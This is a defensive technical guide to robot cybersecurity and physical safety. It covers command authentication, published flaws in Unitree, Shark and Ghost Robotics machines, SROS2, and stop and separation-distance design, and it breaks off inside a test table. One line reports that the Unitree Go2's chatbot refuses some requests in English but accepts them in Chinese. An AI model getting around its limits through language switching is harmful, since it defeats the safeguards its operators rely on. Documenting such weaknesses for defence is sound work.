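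The ten-minute recording of the G1 could catch only two or three of its reports and would probably have missed anything it sends once a day. The plan below therefore takes about ten days.

| Operating state | Minimum recording | What it could uncover |
|---|---|---|
| First start and setup | From power-on until one hour after setup | Connections that open before anyone has agreed to them |
| Parked, app closed, nobody nearby | Seven days, including a weekend | Scheduled uploads and traffic that starts when nobody is watching |
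| Normal work | One full shift | Uploads linked to tasks or new maps |
| Parked, in silence and then near a conversation | One hour each, repeated three times | Traffic that rises with speech |
| Parked, facing a wall and then moving people | One hour each, repeated three times | Traffic that rises with what the camera sees |
| After a blocked route or failed task | One hour | Photographs or logs sent after a fault |
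| Internet cut off and then restored | One hour before and after | Data that the robot saved to send later |

The tester should also connect an ordinary laptop to the robot's network and check whether it can read the camera, microphone or lidar streams. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre found that a listener on the local network could extract these streams from the G1 because the robot's internal messages were not encrypted. The robot fails the test if any stream is readable, even if no data leaves the building.

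Encryption prevents the tester from reading most of the internet traffic, but the robot can still pass or fail on these points:

1. It contacts only destinations in the inventory, and none before someone authorises the connection.
2. The volume stays within an allowance based on the declared data. Reports like the G1's add up to about 1.3 MB a day. An allowance of 5 MB would leave room for overhead, and video at 1 Mbit/s would use it up in 40 seconds.
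3. Traffic doesn't rise consistently when people talk or move in front of the robot.
4. The maker lets the buyer read a sample of the content, for example through an owner's interface like the one for Spot's metrics or on a test unit with logging before encryption.

The volume check catches video well but is poor at catching text. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 900 bytes of text, which averages 0.12 kbit/s. The G1's status reports average the same rate, so a robot that transcribed speech on board could send a full transcript without exceeding the allowance. The comparison between silence and conversation might reveal this, unless the robot saved the text and sent it later. In a room where a transcript would do serious damage, the robot should pass only if its microphone has no power or it has no way to send data out.

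## Controlling who can make the robot move

Staff log in to a tablet before they send the box-carrying robot a request, and an ordinary IT policy covers that login well. But other command paths may reach the same motors without that login. Whoever extends the policy should list every path and determine what prevents a stranger from using it.

A strong login on one path doesn't secure the others. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) reviewed 130 publications relevant to remotely driven four-legged robots and notes that authentication at one layer of the connection doesn't automatically extend to the next.

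| Command path | How a command can bypass the login |
|---|---|
| Wireless setup | The robot accepts instructions over Bluetooth before it has an owner or an account |
| Phone app | Another app on the same phone sends commands through the official one, after the owner has logged in |
| Cloud broker, a server that passes messages between apps and robots | The broker recognises a genuine device but doesn't check which robots it may command |
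| Internal message network | A program or laptop on the robot's network sends messages straight to the motion software |
| Remote operator | Someone joins or takes over a session that the real operator has opened |
| Maintenance access | A service password or USB port gives control of the computer underneath the app |

The maker can supply a first draft of this list, which staff should compare with the radios, ports and accounts they find on the robot. Each entry should state who uses the path, what it checks and whether the owner can switch it off. A site that sets up robots twice a year has no reason to leave Bluetooth setup on in between, but the robot may not give the owner a way to turn it off. Mayoral-Vilches recommended isolated Wi-Fi and disabled Bluetooth for Unitree's robots, but told IEEE Spectrum that owners have to hack the robot to secure it properly.

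### Shared keys and a missing ownership check

Unitree encrypted the Bluetooth messages that set up its Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids, but it built the same keys into all of them. Anyone who extracted the keys could pass as an authorised user of any of these robots within Bluetooth range. Another flaw in the Wi-Fi setup then gave the intruder full control of the robot's computer.

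Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who found the problem, contacted Unitree in May 2025. According to IEEE Spectrum, the company stopped replying in July, and the two published their findings in September.

In 2026 Laflamme found a different fault in the G1 EDU. The robot still accepted the opening Bluetooth messages without pairing, but the later steps required key material specific to that robot. The Hacker News reports that Unitree's cloud supplied this material to any logged-in account without checking that the account owned the robot. Giving each robot its own key therefore added little protection.

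Laflamme had also found two flaws in the Go2. One let a computer on the robot's network send it instructions without logging in. The other let someone who altered an action stored in the phone app run their own code on the robot. The demonstrations in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) start when somebody presses a button on the robot's handheld controller, so even a genuine operator's command can set off an intruder's code.

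| Unitree flaws | Made public | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth setup on four models | September 2025 | On 29 September 2025 Unitree said it had completed most fixes and would release them soon |
| Go2 message network and phone app | February 2026 | Version 1.1.13 contains patches, but the network flaw will probably stay open in EDU versions |
| G1 EDU Bluetooth setup and network access | August 2026 | Unitree added the ownership check in July. Firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack |

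Laflamme hasn't checked the September firmware himself, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The ownership check restricts access to key material but can't take back what someone obtained before July, so an owner should ask whether Unitree has also replaced the keys.

Both sets of researchers said their attacks could spread from robot to robot. Makris and Finisterre said only that the flaw made this possible. Laflamme tried it with his two robots in one room, and says the ownership check blocks the method he demonstrated. His test is good evidence that spread between neighbouring robots was feasible, but it doesn't show how far an attack would travel through a working fleet, where robots may be out of range or run different software.

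Unitree's handling of reports has improved. It opened a security response centre in November 2025, and Laflamme describes its team as prompt and professional but understaffed.

### When one genuine device can command the others

Each Shark robot vacuum had a digital certificate, a file that proves a device's identity to the cloud broker. The broker checked the certificate but let its holder send commands to other vacuums in the same cloud region. A researcher known as tokay0 took a certificate from one vacuum and used it to control another, including its camera, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*.

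He tested this only on vacuums he had bought. In 24 hours he also counted 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region, of which 673,816 replied to a probe. Those replies indicate how many machines one certificate might have reached, but don't show that anyone controlled them.

Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes a security tester who calls the vulnerability an "authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Authentication establishes who is sending a command, and authorisation establishes whether that sender may give it to this robot. Shark used Amazon's cloud, AWS, which already advised limiting a device's permissions to that device and at most very few others. AWS rates broader permissions as a critical fault.

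tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July. The fix was on the server, so owners didn't have to install anything, but they couldn't have fixed it themselves either.

A maker's own credentials can create the same exposure. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics addresses robot security flaw* describes an earlier case in which hackers obtained the management keys for an outside cloud service that Unitree's discontinued Go1 robot dog used, then altered data and gained control. The Hookii lawnmowers, which all shared one login, were similarly exposed.

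### Open controls and a displaced operator

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists three flaws in version 5.5.0 of its app:

- **CVE-2026-12989:** anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi can watch its cameras, steer it and operate its emergency stop without logging in.
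- **CVE-2026-12990:** someone with a modified app can join the operator's session unnoticed, see the video and exercise partial control.
- **CVE-2026-12991:** an attacker on the local network can disconnect the operator, take over and prevent the operator from regaining control.

The last of these is especially dangerous because the person who sees the robot misbehaving may have no working controls. INCIBE reported in July 2026 that there was no fix, and Modern Robotics & A.I. said the same in December. Until there is one, the Wi-Fi password is in effect the robot's only login. Owners should give each robot its own password and keep other devices off that network. They also need to check the cellular link, because ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), which records an earlier Vision 60 flaw, lists 4G/LTE as another way to connect remotely.

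Two consumer machines accepted Bluetooth connections without a login. One of them was the Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that any Bluetooth device in range could connect to it and send it commands. The app's code contained 177 commands, some of which control the motors. The team inferred from the same code that one error might reverse a motor setting, but they didn't confirm this with a working attack. The risk of injury is therefore also inferred, but the inference is reasonable because the machine is strapped to someone's legs.

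The evidence is more direct for the HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner, on which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested 16 commands without logging in, including ones for movement and water spray. The robot also accepted exact copies of commands it had already carried out. The researchers warn that an attacker could switch off the suction while the robot is on a window, but they don't report having tried it.

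### Ten weaknesses in one robot dog

*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the Unitree Go2 from its Bluetooth setup to its circuit board. Its ten findings cover nearly every path in the list above.

| Path | Weaknesses | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless setup | Every unit has the same key. The opening handshake never changes. An eavesdropper with the key can recover the Wi-Fi password | A separate key for each robot and a fresh exchange each time |
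| Phone app | The app accepts any server's certificate. It also relays commands from other apps on the phone | A check on the server and on the source of each command |
| Cloud account | An unclaimed or reset robot goes to whoever registers it first. An attacker can cancel the real owner's registration | Proof of ownership from the robot itself |
| Maintenance access | The service login has a default password that nobody has to change. A USB port allows anyone to copy or replace the software | A forced password change and a port that accepts only approved software |
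| AI model | The chat function refuses some requests in English but accepts them in Chinese | Consistent limits on the model |

Together, the two account weaknesses let an attacker cancel the owner's registration, claim the robot and repeat this whenever the owner gets it back. Only one of the ten weaknesses concerns the AI model, so an organisation that tests a robot mainly by trying to trick its chatbot would miss most of them.

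Huang and colleagues studied one inexpensive robot, so they can't establish their claim that the pattern reflects the whole industry. However, the Shark and Vision 60 cases show that other makers have left out some of the same checks.

### Checking a command before the robot moves

The cases suggest a sequence of checks, most of which need the maker's cooperation, so buyers should put them in the contract. Buyers don't need to wait for the technology to mature. Sabouri rates protections for robot communications as ready for field use, unlike defences for perception, which are still largely experimental.

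**Each robot should have its own identity.** The maker installs a different secret key in each robot, preferably in a chip that never releases it. When the robot connects, the server sends a random number, the robot signs it with the key, and the server verifies the signature. An eavesdropper cannot reuse a recorded reply because the next number will be different. The robot should verify the server in the same way. However, a repair shop that replaces the main board must also register a new identity.

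**The server should check on every request whether the account is allowed to perform that action on that robot.** A valid login is not enough, and hiding a button in the app doesn't stop an attacker, who can contact the server without the app. To claim a robot, the new owner should have to press a button on the machine while the robot proves its identity. A sale or the end of a lease should cancel the previous owner's access, including any keys stored on phones.

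**Set permissions by physical consequence.** IT departments often divide users into viewers, editors and administrators. For the box-carrying robot, the division could follow what a command might do to someone nearby:

| Command | Worst credible effect | Who may send it | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the battery level | Exposes minor data | Anyone assigned to the robot | None |
| Start a stored task | Bumps into someone at limited speed | Trained staff | The task stays within the approved area |
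| Drive the robot or move its arm by hand | Hits someone the operator can't see | Trained operators | A live view of the working area |
| Raise a speed limit or install software | Makes every later movement more dangerous | Maintenance staff | A second person's approval and someone beside the robot |

The physical stop button stays outside this scheme.

**The robot should accept movement commands from only one session at a time.** It should display the operator's name on the tablet and, if possible, on its body. Someone who wants to take over sends the current operator a request. If the operator agrees, the robot stops safely, the old session ends and the new one begins. A supervisor may need to take over without consent if the operator faints or an intruder holds the session. That override should be as visible as a normal handover, and the site should log it. Others with permission can still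 watch the video, but the operator should see who they are.

**Robots should reject repeated and stale commands.** Encryption alone doesn't prevent someone from recording a valid message and sending it again. If each command carries a higher number than the last and a code that reveals any alteration, the robot can reject any command that reuses a number.

Each movement command also needs an expiry time, so that the robot rejects commands that arrive late. Suppose the operator presses "forward", the Wi-Fi stalls for two seconds and somebody steps in front of the robot. When the command arrives, its number is new, so a robot that checked only the number would accept it.

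Sabouri considers delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds acceptable for handheld controllers. Having commands expire after 300 milliseconds would leave some margin. A robot moving at one metre per second would then travel at most 30 centimetres on an old command before it began to brake. A shorter limit would be safer but would cause more stops on a poor connection. The robot and tablet need synchronised clocks, unless the robot sends out a short-lived code that each command must include.

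**Dangerous modes should require someone on site.** Setup, manual arm control with the safety limits relaxed, and changes to safety settings should work only after someone turns a key or presses a button on the robot. Being within Bluetooth range isn't enough, because the datasheet for the HOBOT's radio module lists a range of about 70 metres, which could include the street outside. A technician may have to travel for hours to reach a robot in a remote substation, so the owner might allow remote diagnosis but still require someone on site to change safety settings.

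**Each credential should reach only a limited number of robots.** A robot's own certificate should not let anyone command other robots. An operator's login might cover the five robots on one floor for one shift, and a technician's might cover a single robot until the repair is finished. The maker sometimes has to reach the whole fleet, for instance to distribute an urgent fix. It can reserve fleet-wide access for a separate credential that requires two people's approval and can't send movement commands.

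### What SROS2 secures inside the robot

These checks are also needed on the robot's internal network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes an unauthenticated bridge on the G1 EDU that connected the local network to the internal message network. An intruder could use it to publish control messages.

SROS2 is a set of tools for switching on and managing the security features that ROS 2 leaves off by default. In the box-carrying robot, they would work as follows:

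1. The owner creates a certificate for each program, or for a group of programs that share an identity. Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security* calls such a group an enclave.
2. The owner signs a permission file for each enclave. The planning software may publish target speeds, for example, while the camera software may publish only images.
3. When a program starts, the others verify its certificate and permissions before exchanging data with it.
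4. The programs encrypt their messages. According to *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), this prevents outsiders from reading them or feeding old ones back into the network.

A stranger's laptop would then have no valid certificate, so the motion software would ignore its speed commands. Surve and colleagues list this rejection of unauthorised publishers as a defence for humanoids. They also mention two DDS settings that limit stale data. "Lifespan" discards messages older than a set age, and "deadline" flags an expected message that hasn't arrived.

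SROS2 is much weaker against a program or robot that already has a valid certificate. *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports four flaws that an attacker who controls one robot in a group could exploit. The attacker could keep using an old permission file after the owner had replaced it, and could keep revoked access by not restarting the robot's programs. Default settings revealed which programs communicated with each other, and many sample permission files contained information about other robots.

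Deng and colleagues tested the first three flaws with three small wheeled robots in a model of an Amazon warehouse. The hostile robot published false positions for another robot, so the central controller planned a wrong route and the victim hit walls and other robots. Switching on the victim's local obstacle avoidance prevented the crashes that SROS2 had not, but the robot stopped and could no longer do its job. The team also notes that SROS2 kept no logs, which makes it hard to identify the culprit.

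The ROS 2 developers responded by adding instructions for revoking certificates by hand. Xia, Gao and Shi (2025) report in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* that an administrator must still either wait for credentials to expire or replace the security files and restart the programs. A walking robot must be parked safely before the restart. Short-lived certificates reduce the wait, but a robot whose certificate expires during a task needs a defined way to finish or stop.

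Xia and colleagues also found that a malicious program could start a second program that wasn't bound by the first one's restrictions, and pass it any leaked credentials. This matters because 45 of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects they examined used packages from outside developers. Keeping each package's credentials in a separate container, where other packages can't read them, would limit the damage.

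Even when all the software works as intended, a program that receives a message can't determine which permitted publisher sent it. If the planner and the remote operator both publish to the speed topic, the motion software can't give the operator's commands priority. A designer can solve this by giving each source its own topic and adding a small program that forwards commands from only one source at a time.

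*Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows that SROS2 protects messages in transit but can't guarantee that the program publishing them is trustworthy.

*ROS2 Connect* (2026) describes a stricter gateway for the link to a remote operator. It exchanges no data until the operator's device has authenticated, and then relays only the topics, services and actions listed in advance. An owner could leave software installation off that list so that a stolen operator login couldn't be used to install software.

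### What the protection costs in time

Encrypting and checking a message takes time, which matters more for a balancing robot than for a database. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) measured DDS security on wired and wireless links. Security added a fixed overhead to every message, so the slowdown was most noticeable for small ones. Protecting several messages as a batch reduced the overhead per message. Batching suits sensor logs, but a motor command shouldn't have to wait for a batch to fill.

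Whether the extra delay matters depends on the path. Suppose an unprotected message takes 0.2 milliseconds and a protected one takes 0.8. A tablet that sends ten commands a second has 100 milliseconds for each, so the extra 0.6 is negligible. A balance controller that runs 1,000 times a second has one millisecond for all its work in each cycle, and the protected message would use most of it.

Every path that crosses a radio link or leaves the robot should therefore have full protection. For the fastest links between the controller and the joints, the maker may have to use dedicated encryption hardware or rely on a sealed casing and a separate internal network. The maker should measure both the average and the longest message delay under full load, because a single late message can upset the robot's balance.

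Sabouri warns that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step on the stairs and fall, but accepts delays of up to 200 milliseconds on handheld controllers. The two figures are compatible if the robot's onboard computer controls its balance and the operator's link carries only less time-sensitive instructions, such as direction and speed. A buyer should confirm this before adding a VPN to the link.

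### Four tests of the command paths

Staff should run these tests with the robot unloaded and fenced off, and someone standing next to the physical stop. They should use only their own robots and accounts, and get the maker's written permission before testing its cloud. The maker may have to provide a test tool, because the ordinary app might hide a forbidden button even though the server still accepts the command.

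| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Second account | Logs in with a genuine account that isn't assigned to the robot, then requests its status, a movement and a change of owner | The server refuses all three requests. The robot stays still and the real operator keeps control |
| Copied credential | Uses a test copy of one robot's credential on another computer and tries to command a second robot. Cancels the credential and tries to connect again | The server refuses every command to the second robot. After cancellation, the copy can't connect at all. If the key is in a protected chip, copying it should fail in the first place |
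| Repeated command | Records a harmless command, such as switching on a light, and sends it again unchanged. Then delays a new command until it has expired | The robot carries out the original once and rejects both the repeat and the expired command |
| Previous owner | Transfers the robot to a new account while the old owner's phone stays logged in. Tries the old phone over the internet and over Bluetooth, before and after a factory reset | The old phone gets no video, status or control, and can't reclaim the robot or cancel the new registration |

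In each case, the logs should also record the refused attempt, with the time and the account or device involved. If the robot moves when it shouldn't, staff should close that command path, or keep people out of the robot's reach, until the maker fixes the fault.

The tests need repeating after software updates and at regular intervals in between. Unitree added its ownership check and Shark narrowed its permissions on their own servers, so a later server change could undo either protection without altering anything on the robot.

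## Keeping people safe when the network or computer is compromised

An intruder who takes over a robot's main computer can switch off the checks on who may send commands. The intruder can then drive the box-carrying robot and swing its arm at will. People nearby are safe only if something outside that computer limits the robot's movements and can stop it. Feng and colleagues describe the physical hardware as the last line of defence and recommend safeguards there that block unsafe commands as the robot carries them out.

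### Protection that doesn't depend on the main computer

**An independent safety controller** is a small computer or a set of relays with its own sensors and its own switch for motor power. On the box-carrying robot, it would read the laser scanners and wheel speeds directly and stop the robot when a person came too close. It shouldn't rely on the main computer to detect people, because an intruder could make that computer report an empty room.

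The main computer must also be unable to reprogram the safety controller. On the MiR-100 transport robot, anyone on the Wi-Fi could have reprogrammed it. A key switch inside the casing can block such changes, but a technician then has to visit the robot for every legitimate change.

**Hard limits** cap the robot's speed, force and reach. The safety controller can measure the speed of each joint and remove power when one moves too fast. The maker can limit force by fitting weaker motors or a clutch that slips. A steel end stop limits reach whatever the software does, while a boundary stored in the safety controller is easier to adjust when the shelves move.

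The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 accepts less reliable safety functions for a class of robots with especially low limits on weight, force and speed. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the moving arm of such a robot weighs at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag) and moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second. Many arms that lift boxes would exceed these limits, and even a weak arm is dangerous if it holds a knife.

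**A watchdog timer** stops the robot when an expected message doesn't arrive in time, whether because a computer crashed, a link broke or the network was too busy to deliver it. The robot also needs hard limits, because the timer can't detect a compromised computer that keeps sending the expected message while driving the robot at someone.

### Attacks on safety systems

In 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues took over the main computer of an ABB industrial arm that worked inside a cage (*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*). They then replaced the software on its handheld control unit, which didn't check whether the new software came from ABB. The unit's screen then showed the motors off and the arm in manual mode, when the motors were on and the arm was in automatic mode. An operator who believed the screen could have walked within the arm's reach.

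The emergency stop on this arm was better protected because it was wired to a separate safety board, made mostly of relays and fixed circuits, which users couldn't program. The experiments didn't defeat this board, so an operator who noticed the danger could still have stopped the arm. But Quarta and colleagues warn that a misled operator would react too slowly to a quick, unexpected movement.

They were more worried about robots that replace such wiring with software. ABB's YuMi, which works beside people without a cage, used software to switch between manual and automatic mode. The team had no YuMi to test but found evidence in its code that an attacker could change the mode. They also argued, without testing it, that an attacker could trigger or block an emergency stop sent by radio. ABB patched or mitigated all the vulnerabilities the team reported.

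Triton, malware found in 2017, showed that real attackers target safety controllers. At a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, attackers reached a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers and tried to reprogram them. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led the owner to investigate. The controllers had key switches that could have blocked program changes, but staff had left the switches set to allow them.

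Triton didn't involve a robot, but a robot's safety controller can have the same weakness if a technician's laptop can reprogram it over the network. As with the MiR-100, staff might not notice an attack until the robot hit someone, so they need to test its safety functions regularly.

Quarta and colleagues found that the robot safety standards of the time didn't explicitly account for attackers. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 editions of ISO 10218 now require a cyber threat assessment and measures against corrupted or delayed safety messages. The new editions also require checksums for safety settings. A checksum is a short number calculated from the settings, which changes if someone alters them. The owner should keep a copy of the checksum away from the robot, since an intruder may be able to replace one stored beside the settings.

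Older robots remain in use. *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, a follow-up to the 2017 experiments, points out that factories can't promptly replace devices designed to trust every component and network around them. The owner of such a robot may have to add a fence, an external safety controller or a separate network.

### The three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the motor power.

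| Category | What happens | Effect on the box-carrying robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off immediately | Brakes may stop it abruptly, and the load may swing |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then power goes off | It slows smoothly, then the brakes hold it |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and power stays on | The motors hold the arm in place, ready to continue |

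An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. The best choice depends on what the machine does without power, so the category numbers are not a safety ranking.

A category 0 stop is the most reliable against an intruder because it doesn't depend on the main computer. Category 1 and 2 stops need something to control the braking, and if that is the main computer, an intruder can make it ignore the stop request. As a backup, a designer can have the safety controller request a controlled stop, check whether the robot is slowing down, and remove power if it hasn't stopped within a set time.

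### How a delay increases the required distance

A robot without a fence can use speed and separation monitoring, in which a safety system measures the distance to each person and slows or stops the robot before it gets too close. The usual formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give it as:

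S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S is the distance the robot must keep from a person. S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that enters the detection area before the sensor registers it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

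ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) now includes most of ISO/TS 15066 and covers the separation distance in its own binding annex, Annex L. Designers should check their calculation against it.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot approaches at 1.0 m/s. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The three margins add up to 0.3 metres. For constant speeds, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives S_h as the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the reaction and stopping times, and S_r as the robot's speed multiplied by the reaction time. If someone delays the stop signal by half a second, the reaction time grows from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds.

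| Part of the distance | Normal | Stop signal delayed by 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m | 1.6 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 1.6 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m | 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6 m |
| Braking distance | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Margins | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| **Required distance** | **1.4 m** | **2.7 m** |

The required distance nearly doubles even though the brakes work perfectly and nobody has forged a message. The person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, so every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres to the required distance. A robot set to keep 2.0 metres away can tolerate only about 0.23 seconds of extra delay.

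A **wireless stop** is a poor main protection. If a ceiling camera detects people and sends the stop signal over Wi-Fi, an attacker can make the robot unsafe by slowing the network. If the signal never arrives, no distance between the person and the robot is enough. Laser scanners wired to a safety controller on the robot avoid this problem, and a wireless stop can serve as additional protection.

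**Human incident response** is much too slow. If a supervisor watching the robot needs two extra seconds to notice the danger and press a button, that delay adds 5.2 metres, for a total of 6.6 metres. Security analysts can still find the intruder and protect the next person, but the calculation must assume that nobody intervenes.

A hard speed limit helps even when the signal is late. If the safety controller held the robot to 0.25 m/s and the brakes slowed it at the same rate as before, the delayed distance would fall from 2.7 to about 1.6 metres, most of which is the distance the person walks. Every trip would take four times as long, so a site might apply this limit only when people are nearby.

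The values in the formula also change without an attack. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, load, floor surface, wear and dirty sensors as causes. In its example, weaker brakes, a reaction 60 milliseconds slower and less certain sensing add 0.956 metres to the required distance. The weaker brakes account for 0.70 metres of that, and the new total is about 2.86 metres. A distance calculated from the braking of a new, unloaded robot on a dry floor may therefore be too short.

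Sites with fixed sensors, such as a light curtain across an entrance, use a different standard, ISO 13855. Drives and Controls gives the 2024 edition's formula as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z, where K is the approach speed, T the overall response time, D_DS an allowance for reaching past the sensor and Z a supplement. A delay increases T, so it lengthens the distance S too. ISO (2024) also added a calculation for mobile machines that people may approach from unpredictable directions, which suits a robot in an open stockroom.

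### When cutting the power injures someone

Most machines come to rest when a stop cuts their power, but a walking humanoid falls. Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. They argue that a legged robot has to balance actively to stay in a safe state.

One setup places a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid in a partly enclosed cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. When someone breaks the curtain's beam, a certified safety controller sends a wireless stop message. Software on the robot receives the message and commands the balance controller to bring the robot to a standstill on its feet.

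The external equipment accounts for about 0.1 seconds of the response, and the robot's movement takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, assuming normal wireless delays. If the message takes the full 192 milliseconds that the watchdog allows, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. Even in 1.1 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.8 metres, which is more than the cell's shorter side. The light curtain may therefore have to stand well outside the area where the robot works.

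A two-legged robot can't always stop faster. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but mid-step it usually has to put its foot down first. Braking too hard can knock it over, so the protective stop itself can cause an injury.

Ding and colleagues could assess the external equipment by established methods, but not the robot's response. A comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, which cuts the power with two monitored switches, has an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the humanoid's balance software. The robot's stop is also hard to classify. The team tentatively compares it to category 1, but the robot stays powered while it stands, as in a category 2 stop. If the robot crouched or sat down stably and then switched off, the stop would fit category 1.

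An intruder who controls the robot's computer can defeat this arrangement, because software on that computer receives the stop message. The robot can keep walking even after the safety controller sends a valid stop. Until makers put the balance software on protected hardware, the main defence is to keep people farther away than the robot can reach or fall.

An intruder may be able to make a robot fall without sending it a command. *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots* (Giaretta and Loutfi, 2024) describes a hypothetical attack that slows the data from a humanoid's gyroscope just enough to make it lose its balance. This would be harder to detect than switching the sensor off. A watchdog for balance data therefore needs a much shorter time limit than one for the operator's tablet, and it should trigger while the robot can still steady itself.

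Other machines have the same problem in simpler forms. A gripper that needs power to stay closed drops its load when the power fails. A spring can keep it closed, but the gripper could then trap someone's hand, so a person nearby must be able to open it without power. A window-cleaning robot needs power for the suction that holds it to the glass. Its stop should halt the wheels but leave the suction on, and a rope should catch the robot if the battery runs out before anyone arrives.

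### Choosing a safe state for each mode

One safe state rarely suits everything a robot does. For each operating mode, the designer can identify the worst moment for a failure, such as when the arm is fully extended with the heaviest box. The robot needs a safe state that injures nobody at that moment and lasts until someone arrives. The designer should then list everything that state depends on, because a safe state that needs the main computer may not be available during an attack.

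| Machine and mode | Safe state | When the connection is lost | If the main computer is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box carrier, driving or lifting | Stationary, brakes on, load held | Stop and stay stopped | The safety controller cuts motor power, and springs hold the brakes and gripper closed |
| Box carrier, under remote control | As above | Stop before the delay uses up the distance margin, and don't switch to automatic mode | As above |
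| Box carrier, under repair | Motor power locked off, arm propped up | No change | No change, because the motors have no power |
| Humanoid, walking | Balanced standstill, then a stable crouch with power off | Stop walking and crouch | A barrier keeps people beyond its reach, and a separate switch cuts the power |
| Window cleaner | Wheels stopped, suction on | Stop and sound an alarm | A separate circuit keeps the suction on, and a rope limits a fall |

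A robot that stops whenever it loses its connection may block an evacuation if it is in a doorway, and Wi-Fi gaps between metal shelves could halt it several times a day. It could instead continue slowly to a parking place using only its onboard sensors, which is reasonable if the independent safety controller still limits its speed and detects people. Without that protection the robot should stop, because staff can't tell whether a weak signal or an intruder caused the lost connection. Staff also need a way to release the brakes and push a stopped robot out of a doorway.

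After any stop, the robot should wait for someone to check the area before it moves again. Otherwise an attacker who interrupts the connection for a few seconds could make the robot start moving just as a person walks up to see what is wrong.

### Who should be able to trigger a stop

A stop button that needs no password allows nuisance stops, which can be expensive. Quarta and colleagues quote an estimate by a manager at the robot maker FANUC that unplanned downtime can cost up to $20,000 a minute. Frequent nuisance stops can also reduce safety, because annoyed staff may start to bypass the protection.

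Requiring a login to stop a robot would prevent most nuisance stops, but it could also block a necessary one if the user is locked out, a certificate has expired, or the only person nearby is a visitor without an account. Robots should therefore require a login only for stop commands that arrive over a network. The Vision 60 does not require one for those commands.

Some portable wireless stop buttons send a message only when somebody presses them, so an attacker who jams the radio can prevent the stop. Others send a signal several times a second that allows the robot to move, and the robot stops when the signal no longer arrives. Jamming that signal stops the robot, but so does a weak battery or a metal shelf in the way.

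Continuous permission is usually the better design near people, because a missing stop tends to do more harm than an unnecessary one. The permission signal needs protection against forgery and replay, or an attacker could keep the robot moving after the operator has pressed the stop button. Stopping the robot needs no login, since anyone can do it by interrupting the signal. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 supports parts of this design. Hartmann and colleagues report that the standard requires wireless handsets to be paired with a robot, detect a lost signal and identify which robot they control.

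This works only if an unnecessary stop is harmless. If any stop makes a humanoid fall, the owner must either let passers-by topple it or leave them unable to stop it. Two buttons can reduce the problem: an exposed one that requests a controlled stop, and a covered one that cuts the power, to be pressed if the robot doesn't stop. Both should be wired to the safety controller, because an intruder on the main computer could otherwise disable them.

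### Tests during movement

Ding and colleagues cut the humanoid's connection in four ways: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, disconnecting its cable and stopping the safety controller. They tested each one three times, and the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but twelve successes are consistent with a fall in roughly one stop out of five. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot falls in fewer than 1% of stops would take about 300 stops without a fall.

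They didn't test delayed messages or a flooded network. An acceptance test should include both, as well as a main computer that disobeys.

| Test | What the tester does while the robot moves | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
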